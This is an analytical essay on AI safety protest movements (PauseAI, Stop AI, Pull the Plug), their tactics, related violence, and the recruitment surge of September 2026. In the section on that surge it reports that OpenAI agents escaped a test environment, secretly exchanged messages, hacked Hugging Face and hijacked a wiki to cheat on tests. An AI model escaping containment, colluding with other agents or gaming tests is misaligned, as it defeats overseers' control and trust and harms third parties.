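Leicht next argues that good AI policy has to change as the technology does, while a mass movement can hardly change its demands without its members feeling betrayed. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Leicht's own example of a single-issue movement was Brexit, but one of his readers pointed out that many Brexit supporters later regrouped behind the same leader with new demands. PauseAI answers that a pause is simple enough to organise around, and that policy groups can work out the details. It also says it would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. That would be hard, because it would have to persuade volunteers who joined a group called PauseAI to stop asking for a pause.

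His third premise is that supporters can't see whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to decide whether to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may also be harmful, for example if a company agrees not to release its strongest model but keeps using it internally. The premise is hard to dispute, and it leaves campaigners judging themselves by laws passed or treaties signed.

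From these premises, Leicht concludes that more popular causes will take over the movement, and that politicians will then respond to a vague public wish for regulation with rules that do little about the most serious dangers. PauseAI concedes that this could happen. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* lists among the strongest objections to PauseAI's work that a mass movement may "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI". PauseAI relies on its name and its control over chapters to prevent this. Those may keep its own members on message, but they don't stop politicians from looking for an easier way to please those members.

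Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives a better reply in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that take part will shape the result. If he is right, safety advocates who don't take part will leave the decisions to AI companies and to campaigners with other priorities.

Leicht also worries that organised support will look fake. Politicians pay attention to spontaneous opposition because it may reflect a much wider mood, and they could dismiss even genuine opposition once they learn that funded groups have encouraged it. He has told a critic that he doesn't object to people getting involved by themselves, only to building a movement strategically. But the Australian staff member who had never heard from a constituent about AI shows the weakness of waiting for people to act alone.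 The 1963 March on Washington also needed organisers to book buses. Hidden funding would be a scandal, but PauseAI campaigns openly under its own name.

His last premise is that experts will get the blame for what protesters do. A radical flank tends to help moderates only when outsiders can tell the two apart, and AI safety groups often share funders, which can make that harder. Some evidence already supports this worry. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but news coverage still mentioned the group. The article argued that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence. That may be true of most of them, but PauseAI can't screen out the exceptions on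 an open chat server.

The shared name also causes trouble. Several people in AI safety have complained about online attacks by the head of PauseAI US on people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them. One of these critics refuses to donate to either organisation, partly because of the shared name, although the head of PauseAI US does not work for the other one.

So far, the record supports Leicht more on reputation than on takeover, since a pause is still PauseAI's main demand. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups are harder to take over and do less damage to others if they fail, but few of them would have reason to ask for a pause.

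### Europe's protests against genetically modified crops

AI protesters see the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s as an encouraging precedent. Its opponents included Monsanto, then worth more than $25 billion, and GM food had not caused any disaster. The protests were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit.

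Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. Several European governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved. The British supermarket Iceland stopped using GM ingredients in 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which led to an EU-wide halt in approvals until 2002.

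The protesters had a good deal of luck. Mad cow disease, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, had frightened people about food in 1996, and news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed a year later. Because these events happened at about the same time as the protests, it is hard to say how much of the change in opinion the protests caused. The case does show that small protests can be part of a successful campaign when the public is already uneasy.

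GM campaigners also had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Green parties sat in several governments, and a few countries acting together could block approvals for the whole EU. Shoppers gained little from GM food, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it, whereas many people use AI every day. The AI industry also has more money for politics. American biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a single pro-AI political network, claims to have raised about as much.

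The biggest difference is what counts as winning. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on only about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the US. European campaigners could still call that a victory, because they had kept the crops out of their own fields. A European ban on training powerful AI would protect Europeans much less if American and Chinese companies carried on training it.

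PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia and leaves the United States to a separate organisation of the same name. Its volunteers hope that enough other governments could push the United States and China towards a treaty. The maths teacher in Australia initially gave a pause treaty about a 15% chance and has since become more hopeful, but still puts the chance well below 50%.

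## Hunger strikes, blockades and disrupted events

PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, two former participants who wanted to use civil disobedience, founded Stop AI in 2024. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, says she threw them out (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

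### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members blocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, employees called the police, who offered to let the group keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused to move. The blockade probably interrupted little work because it was a Saturday, and its value to the group lay in the publicity and the court case that followed.

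Police have arrested several Stop AI members since 2024, but Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. A jury convicted her of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. In June 2026 the court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which custody credits cut to seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August. Some reports called this the first jail sentence for an anti-AI protest, though Reichstadter had already been in the county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

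Stop AI had hoped to make its case to the public through the trial. In November 2025 an investigator for the defence served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. The group announced that a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction. Stuart Russell testified for the defence about how hard it is to guarantee that future systems will be safe. Kaufmyn was surprised that the jurors still convicted her. They had to decide whether she had broken the law, so the verdict doesn't show what they thought of Russell's warnings.

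About 20 protesters came to the press conference where she announced her sentence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Stop AI was already turning from company executives to the city's elected supervisors. Kaufmyn said it was legislators who needed to stop the companies. Unlike OpenAI, the supervisors answer to local voters, but a city government cannot impose an international ban.

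### The hunger strikes and the San Francisco march

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on its managers, directors and employees to stop their work immediately and repair the harm they had done. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days. Morgan (2026) writes that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the protests, but that neither company responded.

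Reichstadter's history of protest limits what a politician could learn about other people's views from his hunger strike. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In Lohmann's model, a leader expects people with such a history to protest whatever the public thinks, and so discounts their protests. Trazzi's background in AI research made his protest a little more informative.

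Trazzi later helped organise a legal march, Stop the AI Race, in San Francisco in March 2026. Nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic, then walked to OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Trazzi called it the largest AI safety protest yet held in the United States. The marchers asked each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing AI development. This demand was easier to meet than Reichstadter's because an executive can make a public promise in a day, and reporters can check whether he has made it. Futurism reported no commitment from any of the three companies.

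Other protesters went back to occupying offices. On 10 August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's office in Washington after two hours.

### Pull the Plug

Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain. Transformer dates its founding to the end of 2025, while the *Guardian* dates its launch to January 2026. The *Guardian* story, which Formosa Deportiva reposted, says the group has about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Pull the Plug has been open about having such a funder, but because it conceals the name, a company whose event it disrupts could reasonably ask whether the money comes from a competitor's employee.

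Pull the Plug says it is non-violent and not opposed to AI. In *Let People Control AI*, the group asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. If the government refuses, the group plans to hold an assembly itself, though its decisions would not be binding. It has called a march in London for 5 December 2026. The invitation mentions misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but not extinction.

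The group's interruptions of industry events have attracted more attention than its assemblies. In September 2026, one member interrupted a panel at a London event held by the design software company Canva and spoke about AI until security removed her. A few weeks later, members entered a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner and told guests that the public had not consented to the industry's plans. Staff forced them out. One of the four people involved, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, had never taken direct action before.

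### How a few people get more coverage than a march

The *Guardian* story opened with the hotel protest and spent several paragraphs on Emma's nerves, the slogans and the activists' removal. It gave one sentence to a rally that hundreds of people held at about the same time outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

One nervous person walking into a hotel makes an easier story than several hundred people standing outside an office. Disruption also creates conflict and can stay in the news longer. A march ends after an afternoon, but a hunger strike gives reporters a reason to come back, and an arrest may lead to a trial, a verdict and a sentence. The blockade of February 2025 was still making headlines in August 2026. Even Futurism's report on the San Francisco march began and ended with Reichstadter's hunger strike from six months earlier.

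Press coverage of a protest doesn't always explain what the protesters want. The headline and summary of *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) cover where the students went, how long they stayed and what happened to them, but describe their aim only as "protesting AI". Coverage of Kaufmyn focused on her age and her time in jail. IBTimes UK had a comparison with Rosa Parks in its headline, and Gazetteer SF mentioned her red sandals and a divorce party that one of the city's supervisors had attended. Both articles explained the ban she wants, but not in their headlines.

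The hunger strikes conveyed the issue better because reporters had to explain why the protesters were refusing food. *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) opened with uncertainty about where the technology is heading, then introduced the people outside DeepMind. Still, many outlets attributed the San Francisco strike to Stop AI, although Reichstadter told Morgan that he had left the group in August after internal disputes. Stop AI says it removed him.

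The speech at the Canva event also got the protester's arguments into the news. In Serbia, Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi* opened with the chaos and the activist's ejection, then quoted her at length and reported her call for a moratorium on new data centres. The Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* quoted her on extinction, drought, regulation and Silicon Valley billionaires. Readers could see that she was angry about many things but would have struggled to name one government decision she wanted.

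A video of the speech received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. Pull the Plug had only about 300 members afterwards, so at most about one in 500 people who liked the video could have joined.

### What disruption does to public opinion

There is hardly any research on disruptive protests about AI, so the evidence comes from protests for other causes. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a large British trial. The researchers collected every mainstream news article about disruptive environmental protest published over two years, then chose 100 at random, with more widely read articles more likely to be chosen. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had not read one.

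Among people who had read nothing, 13% named the environment as one of the country's top problems. The share was 13 percentage points higher among readers. (Vandeweerdt gives the increase as "13%", but a 13% relative increase would have been too small to detect in groups this size.) Support for three environmental policies rose 3 points from 47%, while the share of people who considered themselves environmentalists fell 5 points from 54%. Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change.

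Protests can make an issue more salient while reducing sympathy for the protesters, because people judge the two separately. A news report about a blocked road reminds readers of climate change, but may also make them think they are nothing like the people sitting in the road. The researchers suspect that this is why fewer readers called themselves environmentalists. The two reactions are still partly linked, since readers whose environmental identity fell more also tended to show a smaller increase in policy support.

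The rise in salience may be less impressive because the control group read nothing. An article about a flood might have reminded people of the environment just as well as one about a protest. The rise in policy support is less certain than the other two results. The researchers say it is outside their margin of error, but a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of about four points. The researchers lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm. When they asked twelve colleagues, six thought the gain in policy support mattered more, one thought the loss of identity did, and five were unsure.

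Other experiments are less encouraging for protesters. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about or watched protests of varying severity. Extreme tactics, such as blocking motorways or damaging property, reduced support for the movement, largely because people identified with it less. In most of the experiments, these tactics also reduced support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two newer experiments in which people judged disruptive climate protesters more immoral than moderate ones, felt less connected to them and supported their group less.

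Experiments usually show people a single protest, whereas real campaigns can last for weeks and reach people through hostile newspapers, friendly ones and conversations. To measure the effect of a real campaign, Social Change Lab commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 British adults each, before, during and after protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil in spring 2022. By the last survey, 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them. Yet average support for the group's goals barely moved, from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The surveys had no comparison group unaware of the protests, and news of the war in Ukraine may have hidden some of the protests' effect.

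The group Animal Rising seemed to damage its cause, at least at first, when it disrupted the 2023 Grand National to protest against horse racing. More than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day, and its donations and sign-ups rose sharply. But Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that people who had heard more about the protest thought more about animal welfare but agreed less that society needed to change how it treats animals. The harm was limited to people who already had unfavourable views about animals, who greatly outnumbered those with very favourable views. These are correlations, so hearing about the protest may not have caused all the difference. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* says later research suggests the backlash does not last.

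If existing opinion explains the difference between these cases, AI protesters have some reason for optimism, because many people already distrust the technology and the issue mainly lacks salience. But the public worries more about hacking and jobs than about extinction, so disruption in support of a total ban could be much less popular than disruption in support of regulation.

The choice of target also affects public support. Kylie Fuller and Robb Willer, whose research featured in the webinar *Do disruptive protests work*, analysed protests by Animal Rising and Just Stop Oil and ran two British experiments. They found that disruption with little obvious connection to its cause reduced support for the protesters but often brought more coverage and donations. If the same holds for AI protests, blocking OpenAI's door or interrupting an Nvidia executive should annoy people less than blocking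 a road, because the connection to AI is obvious, though it may also be less newsworthy.

### Would moderate AI groups benefit?

Even an unpopular group might help its cause by making other groups look reasonable, which is called the radical flank effect. Vote Earth Now describes a study which found that public support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, had increased two weeks after Just Stop Oil blocked a major road around London in November 2022. James Ozden, who co-wrote the study, compared the effect to a good cop and a bad cop.

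Maxime Fournes of PauseAI expects the opposite for AI. He calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and thinks the companies will use it to portray the whole movement as criminal. Nobody has tested which prediction is right. But the British public had known Friends of the Earth for decades, while few people could say how PauseAI differs from the similarly named Stop AI. PauseAI's joint march with Pull the Plug also makes it harder for PauseAI to present itself as the moderate alternative.

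### Threats and violence

In autumn 2025 Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought very frightened people tend to shut down. Kirchner preferred the group's original, more radical message. That November Kirchner allegedly assaulted Hall during an argument and reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him. When he disappeared days later, the group feared he might attack OpenAI and alerted the company and the police. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. No attack took place, and he was still missing in July 2026.

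The 20-year-old man arrested over the April 2026 attack on Altman's home had joined the public forums of both Stop AI and PauseAI. Stop AI says he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Stop AI also condemned the attack, and both groups said he had never been a member. The Week's *AI* reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and that some people on social media praised him as a hero.

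Other attacks took place that year. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt. Abrams (2026) points out in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents had objected to the project, but only one person responded with violence. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people for allegedly firing a gun near the house, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they were targeting him. In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres.

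No published poll isolates the effect of these attacks on public opinion. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from March, before the attacks, in which 26% of voters had positive views of AI. An autumn poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 57% of Americans considered AI bad for society. The two polls asked different questions, and much other AI news appeared between them. Neither measured opinions of the campaign groups, whose reputations were most at risk.

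Officials and executives linked the violence to warnings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney whose office had charged Kaufmyn, responded to the attack on Altman's home by criticising "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. In Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blames "doomers" and negative coverage for the wider public backlash. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence.

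Her argument is plausible, but it also applies to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with those seeking regulation or a pause, and argued that ignoring peaceful critics can feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also sees nonviolent organising as an alternative to violence. The group's record is mixed, since it warned the police about its co-founder but had also given him a platform. Peaceful opponents may suffer for the violence anyway. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat.

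## The surge of September 2026 and what remained of it

In one week of September 2026, PauseAI recruited as many volunteers as it would have in about three months at its earlier pace. News from inside the AI companies drove this growth. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

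| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents escape a test environment and hack into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and OpenAI admits its agents' role within days |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 AI-company employees ask the US government for tools to pace AI development |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports on the break-in |
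| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| By 14 September | President Trump rejects guardrails on AI |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |

The public learned about the break-in gradually. METR reported only in late August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, Reuters revealed on the weekend before Coxon resigned that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that anyone could edit and used it to cheat in tests.

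### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He posted his resignation on X late on Tuesday 8 September US time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), when it was already 9 September in Britain. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

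Some of Coxon's colleagues quickly confirmed his account of what they believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* also quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying that many researchers held this belief. Hubinger and Coxon both said that current models could not cause extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

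The story lost some of this precision as it spread. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), a London newspaper article, referred to warnings of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade. That combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date, which was several years earlier than Hubinger's.

Coxon gave up some money by leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that it would later.

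In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticised the researcher for offering no documents, naming no dangerous project and giving the public nothing to do. His post appealed mainly to other researchers at AI companies, whom he urged to demand different working conditions, and it did not tell other readers how to help. In later interviews he suggested a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

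### Volunteers and "tens of thousands" of sign-ups

PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in, which implies about 50 a week before July. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. These figures come from an early October *Guardian* story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits them to the *Guardian*. They are presumably PauseAI's own counts, covering its groups in 17 countries.

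According to the same story, sign-ups rose fourfold while news about rogue agents was breaking in August and September. If that means sign-ups averaged four times the earlier rate over the two months, PauseAI gained roughly 1,700 volunteers in just under nine weeks. Subtracting the 681 leaves about 140 a week for the rest of the period. On that reading, most of the September peak had faded within a few weeks, though recruitment was still well above its level before July.

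In the issue of 18 September, Foot made the much larger claim that "tens of thousands of people" had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. The article gives no source for the number and no explanation of what signing up involved. They can't all have been volunteers, because PauseAI recruited only 681 volunteers worldwide in its best week. Foot's figure could include people who signed a petition, subscribed to a newsletter or used a form to write to a politician, or it could be wrong.

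These actions require very different amounts of effort. If Foot's number meant 20,000 people, that would be about 29 for each of the 681 new volunteers. Signing up to volunteer is only an offer of help. If one in twenty of these volunteers became a regular organiser, an invented rate, PauseAI would gain 34 organisers, or two for each country where it has a group. Even two experienced organisers could make a real difference to a small chapter. PauseAI had already struggled to train newcomers as fast as they arrived, so some of the 681 may have waited a long time for anything to do.

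Groups that don't warn about extinction also grew. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, said its supporter list had risen from 400 to 4,000 as it campaigned over data centres. The *Guardian* didn't report when that growth happened.

### Why Coxon's post recruited more people than the break-in

Researchers had resigned over safety before. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was "in peril". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the reach of their posts with that of Coxon's, which had more than 150 million views within two days.

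| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Break-in, July 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher quit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Extinction claim with a date | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large break-in by AI agents already in the news | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most Americans opposed local data centres | No | Opinion was just turning | Yes | Yes |
| PauseAI was recruiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
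| Reported response | 6.1 million views | About 1 million views in 48 hours | About 100 volunteers a week | Over 150 million views, 681 volunteers in a week |

A resignation alone doesn't explain the response, since Leike and Sharma also resigned. Coxon's financial sacrifice doesn't explain much of the post's reach either, because the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up his shares. The sacrifice may still have made him more convincing to people who read about it later and wondered whether the warning was a marketing stunt.

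Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen. That could explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike, who left before the backlash began. It doesn't explain why more people joined PauseAI after Coxon's post than after the break-in in July, when the backlash was already under way. PauseAI's ability to recruit doesn't explain the difference either, because it could turn worried people into volunteers in both months. It organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of its volunteers, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused her degree and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned.

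The clearest difference is that Coxon made a plain claim with a date, and a senior researcher still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Coxon also told readers why software that can hack might eventually threaten their families, which people reading about the break-in had to work out for themselves. The break-in probably made his claim easier to believe, and he himself called such incidents "warning shots".

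Press coverage also helped the post spread. Coxon began giving interviews the day he posted, and soon appeared on CNN and in the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED*. But reporters were partly responding to the post's popularity.

Luck may also have mattered. Lichtenberg points to research on information cascades, in which people copy what they see others believe or do because they assume those others know something. An early boost from X's ranking system or a few large accounts could have started a cascade. In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 people chose songs to download from a website, and some could see what earlier visitors in their own group had chosen. The same song could be a hit in one group and do poorly in another. If posts spread in a similar way, Coxon's might have reached far fewer people on another day, and copying its wording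 would not reliably produce the same result.

The response is consistent with the message tests in which extinction came last, because PauseAI gained only one volunteer for every 220,000 views of the post. (Fewer people than that saw it, since one person can account for several views.) It also gives some support to the idea, which those tests did not examine, that extinction warnings can attract volunteers even if they leave most readers unmoved.

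### What research on disasters adds

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal a danger of greater harm, and that affect a particular place or community. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that it mattered a great deal whether organised groups were ready to use the event.

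Environmental groups had wanted stricter rules on oil spills for years before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed a new law the following year. Hurricanes killed people and destroyed whole neighbourhoods, but few organised groups campaigned between storms for better preparation, so political debate after a hurricane tended to focus on relief money.

The Hugging Face break-in fits only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but most people had never used the company's services and the details took six weeks to come out. Coxon's post was sudden and reached officials and the public at the same time, but it did no damage and revealed no new incident. Neither was much like an oil spill, which television crews can film and legislators can promise to prevent.

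John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a focusing event rarely makes an issue prominent by itself. It usually confirms a worry people already have, or follows similar events that have started to look like a pattern. By September people had heard about Hugging Face, the German website and other incidents, and many disliked the industry for different reasons. Coxon's warning gave them a single explanation for why all this mattered. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK had been giving much the same explanation since 2023, and told Foot that "suddenly the message clicks".

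### Did opinion change?

Polls taken before and after the surge are hard to compare because most asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans in a Yahoo News/YouGov survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon's post. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

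The September survey and the one from the previous October can't show whether fear rose or fell, because the result depends on whether people who see a moderate risk are counted. Adding all three September answers gives 63%, ten points above the October figure. But someone who sees a moderate risk may not think extinction likely, and leaving those people out gives 37%, 16 points below the October figure.

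The same problem affects questions about policy. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. The Bryson Gillette poll from autumn 2025 had found 64% either opposed to superhuman AI or willing to accept it only once it was safe. That was a different question, so the lower figure in the Politico poll doesn't show that Coxon made people less cautious. Public First found similar views in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from about 45% to 51% across the six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*.

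YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* contains the closest thing to a repeated question, a trend in American opinion. The share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. A three-year comparison can't show how much of the change happened in one week, but it suggests that the issue had started to divide Americans politically, despite the Future of Life Institute's efforts to recruit famous conservatives.

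In Britain, 75% of adults told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity, so a later poll could hardly have shown a large increase in concern. Opinium asked about policy instead. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported on 23 September that 37% of Opinium's respondents wanted to pause the most powerful AI systems until safeguards were stronger, and another 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether.

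Almost one in four people in the Opinium poll also said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, and most of these said they had only cut down. People often misremember or exaggerate changes in their own habits, so usage records would be better evidence. By late October about half of Britons were still using AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Both findings could be true, since someone who used a chatbot every day in August could have cut down and still use one every week.

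### The London march in November

On Saturday 21 November, PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street. A News reported that hundreds of people took part. The February march past the AI companies' offices had drawn more than 300, by PauseAI's count (2026), so these figures don't show that the crowd had grown.

PauseAI UK's claim that attendance doubles every seven months gives a rough baseline. If 300 people marched at the end of February, attendance would reach about 700 by 21 November at that rate, even without Coxon's help, so a crowd of 400 would have been below the trend. That comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, because Pull the Plug brought about half of the February crowd. Starting from PauseAI's 150 supporters, attendance would reach about 360, so several hundred people would be roughly what the group could have expected before the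 surge.

The November marchers may have had more in common than those in February, many of whom had come because of data centres, water or artists' rights. Three marchers in November, aged 24, 33 and 60, all talked about extinction or humanity losing control, according to Yeni Şafak. Three interviews are too few to show what most marchers thought, and a march led by PauseAI alone would naturally attract people who shared its main concern. Miller had heard a wider range of worries while handing out flyers outside Brixton station in the autumn. People stopped to talk every few minutes, often about children's thinking skills or careless work at the office, and those who mentioned everyone dying were mostly young.

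A fall in public interest after September would be normal. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that people discover a problem with alarm, hope for a quick solution, then lose interest when they realise how much it would take to solve or when another problem replaces it. Coxon's readers had no quick solution, and many also found AI useful. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of Americans who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

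What a group keeps from such a moment depends on whether it can contact people again. Unlike Ekō's petition forms, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* form requires a postcode as well as an email address, and asks whether the person would like to help with tasks such as fundraising or outreach. The group could use the answers to start a local branch or find constituents of a particular MP, but it needs to do so while people still remember why they signed up.

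### Which decisions the surge can explain

Coxon's post came too late to have caused several of the year's political developments. The employees had published their letter in July. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer, under pressure from local opponents. The New York State Assembly's document on pacing appeared on 4 September, and Parliament received an AI bill on 8 September, the day before the post by British time. The break-in could have influenced the letter and the New York document, but not the campaigns against data centres that had begun before it.

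Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, and The Blaze says the warnings prompted him. They probably affected the timing, but Anthropic had proposed a coordinated pause mechanism in June and Amodei had signed the employee letter, so he didn't need Coxon to persuade him. Coxon's post may have had more influence on what he offered. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which partly answered Coxon's complaint that private firms were taking this gamble by themselves. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and had good reason to reassure people after its own staff had confirmed the danger.

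All of this could have happened without PauseAI's new volunteers, because the resignation and the researchers who supported it could put pressure on Anthropic directly, through its staff, investors and reputation. The protests and sign-ups followed from the same news, so it would be wrong to credit them with everything that happened afterwards.

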